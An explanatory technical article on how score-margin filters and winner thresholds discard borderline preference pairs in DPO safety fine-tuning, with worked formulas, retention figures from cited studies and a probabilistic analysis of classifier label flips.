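# Discarding borderline preference pairs in safety fine-tuning: how score-margin filters work, what they remove and what they change

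## What a preference pair is and how a margin filter works

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that makes a language model less likely to produce harmful text, such as insults, threats or instructions for violence. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a good deal of it harmful. Much safety fine-tuning relies on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). Training on the pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. People can mark the responses, but in safety work a classifier often does it instead. The classifier is a separate model that takes a response and returns a harm score, typically between 0 and 1.

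Two responses to the same prompt often get nearly the same score. Many pipelines treat such pairs as ambiguous and keep a pair only if its scores differ by more than a fixed amount, called the margin. This rule is a margin filter, and the pairs it removes are borderline pairs. The argument for filtering is that a tiny score difference may be noise, in which case the pair teaches the model nothing or the wrong thing. But some harm is subtle, and a model may need pairs with subtle differences to learn about it.

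### How pairs are made

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes making preference pairs with human labels by sampling two responses to each prompt from the starting model, showing them to people and recording which one they prefer. Using a classifier instead of people is cheaper and makes it practical to sample more than two responses per prompt.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, for example, Wehner and Fritz (2025) built the preference pairs for their baseline condition from toxic comments in an online discussion dataset. They put each comment into a prompt that asks for a reply. Gemma-3-1B, a small model without prior alignment training, generated five replies to each prompt, using random sampling so that the replies differed. A toxicity classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1. Wehner and Fritz used the lowest-scoring reply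 as the chosen response and the highest-scoring one as the rejected response, and discarded the other three. They did this for 10,000 prompts. They set no minimum difference between the two scores, so five replies that score 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04 still yield a pair.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) calls this way of picking pairs the max-min strategy and treats it as conventional. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) use it for general instruction-following, with five responses per prompt and a ranking model instead of the toxicity classifier. *Less is More* (2025) notes that some schemes sample new responses from the model during training and also pick the pair with the largest gap.

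Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gives the widest gap available among the samples, and adding more samples can only widen it. A small gap therefore means that all the sampled responses scored about the same, whether they were all mild or all toxic. Because each prompt has only one pair, a filter that discards the pair also removes the prompt from the preference data.

Pairs can also come from two different models. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, drew 25 responses per prompt from an ordinary model and 25 from a detoxified version of it, then scored them with Perspective API, Google's automated toxicity scorer. They chose the least toxic response from the detoxified model and took the rejected one from the ordinary model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made 24,576 pairs with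 GPT-2. They let the model continue a Wikipedia sentence normally for the chosen response, then steered it towards toxic text for the rejected one. Steering creates the contrast, whereas a pipeline that samples and scores has to find it among the responses the model happens to produce.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the training method that most of these pipelines apply to the pairs. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model to predict human preferences and then trains the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss computed on the pairs can replace both steps. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs, and for one pair it is

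$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected response (the "loser").
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the model in training to its probability under a reference model.
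- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Wehner and Fritz and Arif and colleagues both use 0.1.
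- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the implicit reward gap, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and it falls as that gap grows.

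Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula by starting from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ for some underlying reward $r$. They then take the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

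The classifier's score $S$ determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but it does not appear in the loss. If training starts from the reference model, every probability ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is 0, so a pair with scores of 0.10 and 0.90 and a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 both have a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, carries the weight $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ for both pairs. The weights diverge later, but they depend on the model's own probabilities, not the classifier's scores. A pair with an implicit reward gap of 2 has a weight of $0.12\beta$, while a pair with a gap of −2, where the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward, has a weight of $0.88\beta$.

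Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, object that DPO uses the order of two responses but ignores how much better one is, even when toxicity scores supply that information. DPO discards less of this information when the labels come from people, because people disagree about nearly equal responses, and over many comparisons their split reflects how close the responses are. A classifier gives no such split. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that a scoring model labels pairs deterministically, so the response with the higher reward always wins and a near-tie gets as firm a label as a lopsided pair.

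Because the loss also depends only on a difference between the two responses, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. This effect is called likelihood displacement and is the subject of *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

### The margin filter and the winner threshold

Write $S(y)$ for the harm score of a response, with higher meaning worse. The score gap of a pair is $S(y_l)-S(y_w)$. A margin filter with margin $m$ keeps the pair only if

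$$S(y_l) - S(y_w) > m,$$

and a winner threshold $w$ keeps it only if

$$S(y_w) < w.$$

Arif and colleagues apply both rules, with a margin of 0.3 and a winner threshold of 0.5 in their toxicity experiments, and give a separate reason for each. They argue that pairs with a marginal safety difference provide weak or misleading signals that can destabilize training. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes the model as hard on a near-tie as on a pair with a large difference. If classifier noise has put the two responses in the wrong order (a label flip), the loss pushes the model towards the worse one.

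The winner threshold is meant to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.6 and the rejected one 0.95. The gap is wide and the order may well be right, but training on the pair teaches the model to prefer a toxic response to a more toxic one. Arif and colleagues use the threshold to keep the model from learning to rank harmful outputs instead of avoiding them.

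Arif and colleagues write their margin rule with an absolute value, $|S(y_l)-S(y_w)|$. This makes no difference if the chosen response always has the lower score, but it could matter in a pipeline that labels responses as chosen or rejected by the model they came from. A pair with a chosen response at 0.45 and a rejected response at 0.05 would pass both the absolute rule and the winner threshold, even though the chosen response scores as more toxic. The signed rule discards that pair. Such reversals should be rare in their data, since they choose the least toxic of 25 responses from the safer model.

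A margin filter also sets a minimum score for the rejected response. Scores cannot go below 0, so with $m = 0.3$ the rejected response must score above 0.3. The filter removes any pair whose rejected response scores 0.25, however harmful that response actually is.

Some safety classifiers label responses as safe or unsafe without giving a graded score. Arif and colleagues use one of these, LlamaGuard-3, in their experiments on refusing harmful requests. They keep only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and this single test serves the purpose of both rules.

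DPO does not use a pair's scores once the pair has passed the filter. It handles a pair with a gap of 0.31 the same way as a pair with a gap of 0.95, so the size of the gap affects training only by determining whether the pair is kept.

### Four invented pairs

The table below applies $m = 0.3$ and $w = 0.5$ to four made-up pairs with made-up toxicity scores.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | $S(y_w)$ | $S(y_l)$ | Gap | Margin filter | Winner threshold |
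|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suggests a calm talk with a noisy neighbour | Abuses the neighbour in obscene terms | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 | pass | pass |
| B | Calls a film dull | Calls the film dull and badly acted | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 | fail | pass |
| C | Insults a colleague | Insults and threatens the colleague | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.36 | pass | fail |
| D | Tells a landlord to check a foreign family's references, as for any tenant | Courteously tells the landlord that foreigners seldom look after a place | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | fail | pass |

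The filter keeps only pair A, a retention rate of 25%. Removing pair B probably loses little, because the choice between its two responses hardly matters. The responses in pair C are ranked correctly, but the better one is still an insult.

In pair D, most readers would see at once that one response is fair and the other prejudiced. The prejudiced response contains no rude words, however, and the imagined classifier gives it a low score, so the filter discards the pair along with pair B. Lowering the margin to 0.15 would keep D and still exclude B. But if the classifier had scored the prejudiced response at 0.09, the gap in D would be 0.05, smaller than the gap in B, and any margin that kept D would also keep B.

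### Three quantities called "margin"

Papers on preference training use "margin" to mean the score gap, the implicit reward gap or a constant in the loss function. A margin filter, as defined above, uses only the score gap.

The score gap comes from a separate classifier or reward model that stays fixed, so it can be computed before training begins and does not change as the language model learns. Its scale depends on the scorer. Toxicity classifiers usually return values between 0 and 1, while reward model scores can differ by several points, so a margin of 0.3 chosen for one scale cannot be carried over to the other.

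The implicit reward gap comes from the language model's own probabilities. It changes with every update, and if training starts from the reference model, it is initially zero for every pair. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) bases a selection method on it. Selection by implicit gap can work in the opposite direction from a margin filter. Huang and colleagues cite work that gets better results from pairs with *small* implicit gaps, which the model does not yet separate. They also show two pairs from one dataset on which the external and implicit criteria disagree. The pair with large gaps of both kinds looks valuable by the external criterion and useless by the implicit one, and the reverse is true of the pair with small gaps of both kinds.

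The two gaps can differ in sign. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 points higher for the correct answer. A margin filter would have kept that pair as a clear contrast. In theory the gaps are equal once the model reaches the optimum for the reward in question, but ordinary DPO keeps widening the implicit gap whatever the size of the external one.

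A margin term inside a loss is a number subtracted from the implicit reward gap before the logistic function applies:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

A margin term in the training loss raises or lowers the required separation between the two responses without removing any data. Meng and colleagues use one fixed positive $\gamma$ for all pairs and a different implicit reward that needs no reference model. Amini and colleagues increase the term with the score gap, so borderline pairs stay in the training set but need less separation.

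## Which margins pipelines use and how many pairs they remove

Safety pipelines share no standard margin, and papers that set one do not always report how many pairs it removed. Reported removal rates vary widely, with one cut removing 12% of the pairs in its dataset and another rule removing 88%. The pipelines use different rules, and different models wrote the responses.

### Three filters in one safety project

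Arif and colleagues filter three kinds of safety data to train what they call safety policy patches. A patch is a short learned prefix to a model's input that makes the output safer without changing the model's weights. They trained one patch against toxic language, one against gender bias and one against compliance with harmful requests.

The margin of 0.3 and winner threshold of 0.5 apply only to the toxicity data. For gender bias, the paper uses a margin of 0.1 on a different score and mentions no winner threshold. For harmful requests, it relies on LlamaGuard-3's verdicts of safe and unsafe. The paper filters pairs to avoid weak or misleading signals, but that doesn't explain why the margin is 0.3 for toxicity and 0.1 for gender bias.

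They also credit the filtering with more stable training and substantially better patches. However, they report no runs without the filters or with a different margin. Their ablations, experiments that change one setting at a time, cover DPO's $\beta$, the length of the prefix and its starting values.

They also don't report how many pairs the filters removed. Their cost comparison lists 1,079 training examples for the Llama-2 toxicity patch, but this is probably the number of prompts they assigned to training before any filtering, rather than the number of pairs that survived it. They tested on 120 prompts, and the two numbers form a 90/10 split of 1,199.

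Their toxicity filter probably removed few prompts, because sampling 25 responses from each model gave every prompt many chances to pass. On the test prompts, the most toxic of 25 responses from the original models scored about 0.87 on average, and between 97% and 99% of prompts led to at least one toxic response. If a prompt's most toxic response scores 0.87, the prompt passes unless the safer model's least toxic response scores 0.5 or more. A margin of 0.3 is therefore lenient here, and it mostly determines which responses form a pair rather than which prompts stay in the data.

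The LlamaGuard-3 rule was probably stricter because it had only one response from the safer model. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, LlamaGuard-3 classified 68% to 70% of the vulnerable models' responses as unsafe and none of the safer models' responses. If results on the training prompts were similar, the rule kept about 70% of pairs and dropped the rest because both responses were safe.

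The bias margin is harder to interpret. The bias score is the average of two measures:

- Explicit bias is the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word such as "he" or "she".
- Implicit bias is the difference between the model's total probabilities for female and male words as the next word, divided by their sum.

On test prompts, Llama-2-7B scored 0.29 for explicit bias and 0.67 for implicit bias, and its debiased version scored 0.00 and 0.36. The average gap in the combined score is 0.30, three times the margin of 0.1. The implicit measure, as Arif and colleagues define it, depends on the prompt and the model but not on the response. It contributes 0.155 to the average gap, so if they scored individual responses this way, a typical pair would clear the margin even if neither response contained a gendered word. The filter would then select prompts on which the two models'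 probabilities differ, regardless of what the responses said.

### Safe and unsafe verdicts on public safety data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied the same kind of rule to two public datasets and counted the remaining pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied 43,452 pairs, and single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, supplied 49,388. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified every response as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

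Of 92,840 pairs, 10,931 survived, a retention rate of 11.8%. The rate was 16.0% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 8.0% for HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues also report how often the chosen response was unsafe and how often the rejected one was safe. The full breakdown follows by subtraction, give or take about 0.1 percentage points:

| Verdict on the two responses | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
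| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

PKU-SafeRLHF loses most of its pairs because both responses are unsafe, since its label marks only the safer of the two. HH-RLHF loses most of its pairs because both responses are safe. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in this dataset often means less helpful, not less safe. In their example, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected one is a refusal.

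Kumar and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs combine an unsafe chosen response with a safe rejected one, while more than four fifths rank one unsafe response above another. They describe the labels as effectively inverted, but these counts suggest that the main problem is pairs with two unsafe responses. Many of these pairs may resemble the invented pair C, which has the right order and a wide gap, so only a winner threshold would remove them.

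The last row of the table also gives a rough measure of the risk in the absolute-value rule that Arif and colleagues print. If safe responses score 0 and unsafe ones score 1, a rule that requires only $|S(y_l)-S(y_w)|$ to exceed 0.3 would keep every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. These pairs make up about 9.9% of HH-RLHF, and almost a fifth of them have the unsafe response marked as chosen. In PKU-SafeRLHF the share is about 2%. Adding a winner threshold removes all these reversed pairs when the scores are 0 and 1, but not always when they are graded.

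The judge's mistakes also affect the counts. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels on 93.0% of 200 responses. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge labeled a response safe that people had labeled unsafe. This kind of error discards a good pair if it occurs on the rejected response, and can let a bad pair through if it occurs on the chosen one. The size of the effect on retention is unknown because the 200 responses came from models answering benchmark prompts, not from the two datasets. The choice of judge could matter more, since Llama-Guard-2, a dedicated safety classifier, matched the human labels on only 84.5% of the same responses.

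Pairs and prompts can also disappear at different rates. Kumar and colleagues built a second dataset from BeaverTails, which has several responses per prompt with human safety labels. They paired every safe response with every unsafe response to the same prompt, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This gave 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as in the first dataset, but covered only 4,617 of the original 16,140 prompts. Part of that loss came from excluding prompts that overlapped with the first dataset. The remaining prompts averaged about ten pairs each, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how many different situations the data covers.

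### Small gaps in general preference data

The best counts of pairs just below a numerical margin come from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from language models, since a safe/unsafe rule can't provide such counts. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult if its two ratings are close, with a default cutoff of 0.5 rating points. They count 7,387 difficult pairs, about 12% of the data. They train on these pairs with a different loss, but a margin filter with the same cutoff would discard them and keep the other 88%.

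The number of pairs removed rises quickly with the cut, though Pang and colleagues give conflicting figures. They say that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than 1.0 point, as do about half in a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. But when they test other cuts on UltraFeedback, they count 18,653 difficult pairs at 1.0 (31% of 61,000) and 30,653 at 1.5 (50%). They also give a second figure for the default cut, about 6,000 pairs. The counts at 1.0 and 1.5 are more specific than "about half", so the better estimate is that a cut of 1.0 keeps about 70% of the pairs. On either estimate, moving the cut from 0.5 to 1.0 more than doubles the number of pairs removed.

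Some of the confusion may come from the rating scale. Pang and colleagues define a difficult pair as one with a gap strictly below the cut, but they also describe 0.5 as the smallest gap in the data, so a cut of 0.5 would catch only exact ties. If their count also includes pairs with a gap of exactly 0.5, it doesn't match their definition. On a scale with half-point steps, the choice between "less than" and "at most" can determine whether thousands of pairs are removed, though it hardly matters for a classifier with finely graded scores.

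UltraFeedback contains exact ties. Pang and colleagues drew from it 2,000 pairs of equally rated good responses and 2,000 pairs of equally rated poor ones.

Pipelines filter by the external score gap partly because it takes little extra computation. They have usually scored the responses already in order to label them, so computing the gap adds almost no work. Pang and colleagues compared the score gap with two selection methods that require calculations from a language model. On 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and eight H100 processors, measuring each pair's DPO loss took about 20 minutes. Computing CHES, a score meant to identify pairs that cause likelihood displacement, took about 50 minutes. Training on the full dataset took about 40 minutes.

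None of these percentages carries over to a new safety pipeline. UltraFeedback's ratings measure general quality, and its responses come from a variety of models. A pipeline that samples all its responses from one fairly safe model will produce fewer pairs with a large difference in harmfulness.

### Why a fixed margin removes more pairs as models get safer

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a pipeline draws $n$ responses to a prompt, and each response is independently toxic with probability $p$. The prompt can supply a pair with a non-toxic chosen response and a toxic rejected one unless all $n$ responses are non-toxic or all $n$ are toxic. The probability of getting such a pair is

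$$R_n(p) = 1-(1-p)^n-p^n.$$

With five responses and $p=0.23$, the chance that all five are non-toxic is $0.77^5$, or about 27%. The chance that all five are toxic is below 0.1%. About 73% of prompts therefore supply a pair. If safety training reduces $p$ to 0.05, the chance of five non-toxic responses rises to 77%, and only 23% of prompts supply a pair. Drawing more responses recovers many of the lost prompts, at a higher cost in generation and scoring:

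| Probability that a response is toxic | Prompts with a pair, 5 responses | Prompts with a pair, 25 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 22% |

This calculation uses a toxic/non-toxic rule, which differs slightly from a margin. If the boundary for toxicity is 0.5, a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 satisfies the rule but fails a margin of 0.3, while a pair with scores of 0.10 and 0.45 passes the margin but fails the rule. Both tests still depend on how far apart the sampled scores are. If safety training halved every score, a margin of 0.3 would remove every pair that a margin of 0.6 would have removed before training. For example, a gap of 0.5 would shrink to 0.25, and the pair would fail the 0.3 margin.

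The percentages in the table are upper limits for a given average toxicity, because they assume that every prompt is equally likely to produce toxic text, and real prompts vary. Suppose one prompt in ten gives toxic responses half the time and the other nine never do. The average probability is still 0.05, but only the first kind of prompt can supply a pair, which it does 94% of the time with five responses. Retention is then about 9%, compared with 23% if all prompts had the same probability. Sampling 25 responses per prompt raises it only to 10%, since the other prompts never produce toxic responses.

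The general reason is that $R_n(p)$ is a concave function of $p$: its curve bends downwards everywhere. For $n>2$,

$$R_n''(p) = -n(n-1)\big[(1-p)^{n-2}+p^{n-2}\big] < 0.$$

For any concave function, the average of its values is at most its value at the average. Retention is a concave function of toxicity, so spreading the same total toxicity unevenly across prompts can lower retention but not raise it.

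Arif and colleagues measured the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic response, once with five responses per prompt and once with 25. Comparing the two figures helps show how much prompts vary, because the first would determine the second if all prompts were equally likely to draw a toxic response. For the detoxified Llama-2 model, 73.3% of prompts drew no toxic response in five attempts, so $0.733^5$, or 21%, should draw none in 25 attempts, and 79% should draw at least one. The measured figure was 46.7%, and the figures for the other two detoxified models fell short of their predicted values by a similar proportion.

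| Model family | Original, 5 responses | Detoxified, 5 responses | Detoxified, 25: predicted if prompts are alike | Detoxified, 25: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 26.7% | 79% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 17.5% | 62% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 7.5% | 32% | 16.7% |

The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tests may have used different set-ups. Arif and colleagues report that the patched Llama-2 model gave toxic responses to 18.3% of prompts with five samples but 12.5% with 25. The percentage should not have fallen if only the number of samples changed. Still, all three detoxified models fall well below the prediction, as they would if toxicity were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

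The columns for five responses also give an upper limit on retention, without assuming that prompts are alike or that responses are independent. A prompt with no toxic response cannot supply a toxic rejected one, so a pipeline that sampled five responses from the original Llama-2 model could get a pair from at most 92.5% of these prompts. If it sampled from the detoxified version, the limit would be 26.7%. At those rates, at most about 998 or 288 of 1,079 training prompts would supply a pair. Arif and colleagues used prompts known to provoke toxic text, so everyday prompts would probably supply fewer pairs.

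Filtering also changes which prompts remain. Suppose half the prompts have a toxicity probability of 0.30 and half have a probability of 0.01. With five responses each, about 83% of the first half and 5% of the second half supply a pair. Prompts that readily provoke toxic text then make up 94% of the training data, leaving few prompts on which the model fails only occasionally.

Pipelines can avoid the shortage by taking rejected responses from a less safe model, as Arif and colleagues do. Those responses stay toxic however safe the trained model becomes, though they may no longer resemble its own mistakes. Pipelines can also rank the pairs and keep a fixed share, as Pang and colleagues do when they test CHES, keeping 50% or 90%. Ranking by score gap would keep the same share of pairs as a model became safer, but the smallest retained gap would shrink, and pairs that a fixed margin would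 have rejected as borderline would return to the training set.

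## What probability theory predicts about small score gaps

The main reason for discarding a borderline pair is that its label may be wrong. A few assumptions about the classifier's errors give a flip rate, the probability that the label is reversed, which determines what DPO learns from the pair. The same assumptions imply that most of the pairs a margin filter removes are labeled correctly, and that the pairs it keeps do little to stop DPO from widening the implicit reward gap.

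### How often a small gap has the wrong sign

Suppose each score equals the response's true harmfulness plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A score gap contains two errors, one from each response, so the error in the gap has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. Suppose also that all true gaps are equally likely before the classifier scores anything. Given an observed gap $d$, the true gap then follows a normal distribution centred on $d$. The pair is a label flip if the true gap is below zero, which has probability

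$$e(d)=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table gives the results for $s=0.1$. Its last two columns also assume that observed gaps spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Score gap | Flip rate at this gap | Flip rate among all pairs below it | Share of all flips below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 43% | 38% |
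| 0.10 | 24% | 36% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 7.9% | 26% | 91% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 19% | 98% |

A margin of 0.3 removes nearly all the flips, but 81% of the pairs it removes are in the right order, which is more than four correct pairs for every flip. The ratio is highest between 0.2 and 0.3, where raising the margin removes about 23 correct pairs for each additional flip.

Most flipped pairs are also near-ties. When a pair with an observed gap of 0.05 is in the wrong order, its chosen response is on average only about 0.10 more harmful than its rejected one, but DPO still gives the pair full weight.

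The flip rate depends only on the ratio of the gap to $s$, and $s=0.1$ is just an illustration. With $s=0.2$, the flip rate at a gap of 0.3 is 14%. With $s=0.05$, it is about 1 in 90,000, and at a gap of 0.1 it is 8%. A single value of $s$ can't be right for the whole scale, because a score near 0 or 1 has less room for error than one in the middle.

Assuming that all true gaps are equally likely can make wide observed gaps look more reliable than they are. If a fairly safe model wrote all the responses, the true gaps might instead follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. An observed gap of 0.3 would then more often be a small true gap plus a large error, and the flip rate would rise from 1.7% to 11%. So as a model gets safer, a fixed margin keeps fewer pairs, and a larger share of the pairs it keeps are flipped.

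Flip rates above 10% seem plausible in real preference data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five public preference datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with the recorded order for only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of them. If the original labels and the reward model were equally error-prone and their errors independent, each would have misordered 11% to 18% of the pairs. These are general instruction datasets. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement comes from nearly identical responses, for which neither order is really wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for training on doubtful labels, treats such ties separately from flips because DPO pushes the model toward one response even when neither is better.

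### What flips do to the implicit reward gap

Take a group of pairs that the model treats alike, with a share $e$ of them flipped. If the model gives the truly better response an implicit reward gap of $u$, the average DPO loss is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(u)-e\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u)-(1-e)$, which is zero at

$$u^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general form of this standard result, which is that the best-fitting gap equals the log-odds that the label favours one response over the other. The best-fitting gap is 4.1 at a flip rate of 1.7%, 1.15 at 24% and 0.57 at 36%. Flips therefore weaken the preference that DPO learns, and at a flip rate of 50% it learns no preference.

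Even small implicit reward gaps correspond to large changes in the model. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.57 means training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 290. A gap of 4.1 means a factor of about $4\times10^{17}$. Spread over two responses of 100 tokens each, this larger factor is a change of only about 20% in the probability of each token.

*Less is More* bases its case for filtering on a related effect, which it calls parameter shrinkage. It assumes that a response's true reward is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\omega^*$. A labeller perceives the true reward gap plus an error $\zeta$, and prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}+\zeta)$. The logistic curve $\sigma$ flattens as its input rises above zero, so an error that lowers the perceived gap reduces this probability by more than an equal error in the other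 direction raises it.

Suppose the true gap is 2 and the error is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The labeller then prefers the better response with probability 0.95 or 0.73, which averages 0.84, compared with 0.88 without the error. A model that fits the average learns a gap of 1.67 instead of 2. Over the whole dataset, scaling $\omega^*$ down therefore gives a lower loss than leaving it at its true value.

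The proof assumes that the error averages zero and is small compared with the true gap. The second assumption fails for borderline pairs, but the conclusion still holds for them if the error is symmetric around zero, because errors in the wrong direction weaken the preference more than equal errors in the right direction strengthen it. Shrinkage alone is still a weak reason to discard data. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion, the model still ranks responses correctly, and a smaller $\beta$ restores the strength of the preference.

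Selecting pairs with a large observed gap tends to favor those whose error happened to be positive, so their labels are more one-sided than the true rewards justify. Training on these pairs inflates the weights, and *Less is More* presents this as compensation for the shrinkage. The analysis doesn't give a margin at which the two effects cancel, and too high a margin would inflate the weights by more than the shrinkage reduced them. The paper's support for choosing large gaps therefore comes mainly from its training results on general data.

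### How much data outweighs random flips

Borderline pairs still push the model in the right direction on average. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the net push from a group with flip rate $e$ is a fraction $1-2e$ of the push from a group with perfect labels. That fraction is 97% at a gap of 0.3, 52% at 0.1 and 28% at 0.05.

Whether a weak push helps depends on what else is in the data. Suppose ten pairs with a gap of 0.3 all teach the model to avoid obscene abuse. Counting each correct pair as $+1$ and each flip as $-1$, their total push averages 9.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding ten pairs with a gap of 0.05 that teach the same thing raises the average to 12.4 but the standard deviation to 3.1. It is better to filter out the extra pairs because they add more noise than signal.

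Suppose that one kind of harm, such as polite prejudice, appears only in borderline pairs. With ten of these pairs and a flip rate of 36%, correct labels outnumber flipped ones 73% of the time and equal them 17% of the time. With a hundred pairs, correct labels outnumber flipped ones 99.7% of the time. The filter would remove all hundred, leaving no examples of that harm in the training data.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a bound that puts a price on flips. With $n$ pairs, $k$ adjustable parameters and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the error in the trained policy is at most of the order of

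$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

To keep the bound constant, $n$ must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. By this measure, one perfectly labelled pair is worth about 13 pairs with a gap of 0.05, or about 4 pairs with a gap of 0.1. The bound applies to a simplified policy and a corrected version of the DPO loss. Unlike ordinary DPO, the corrected loss subtracts the expected effect of flips, which requires a known flip rate.

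Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a limited number of training steps, which is closer to how developers fine-tune models. They assume that the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers, each a single token. With enough data and well-separated clusters, the trained model misorders almost no new pairs as long as the flip rate stays below

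$$\frac12-O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 reduces the square root from 0.083 to 0.030. Reducing $\gamma$ from 2 to 0.1 raises the factor in front of it from 2 to 21. Random flips are therefore tolerable if the model already represents the relevant distinction clearly, and much more damaging if it doesn't. Subtle harm may well fall into the harder case, though the theorem concerns short answers and says nothing about the quality of longer text.

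These results account only for flips, but removing pairs also introduces error. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) divides the error of methods that defend against deliberate flips into the bias that the defence would introduce even if every label were correct and the effect of the flips that survive it. For a margin filter, this means that a higher margin reduces the damage from surviving flips but makes the training data less representative of the full range of pairs.

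### Why filtered labels have no finite optimum

The best-fitting gap $\log((1-e)/e)$ grows without limit as the flip rate $e$ approaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify this as a weakness of DPO. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability for any $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model no longer restrains the policy.

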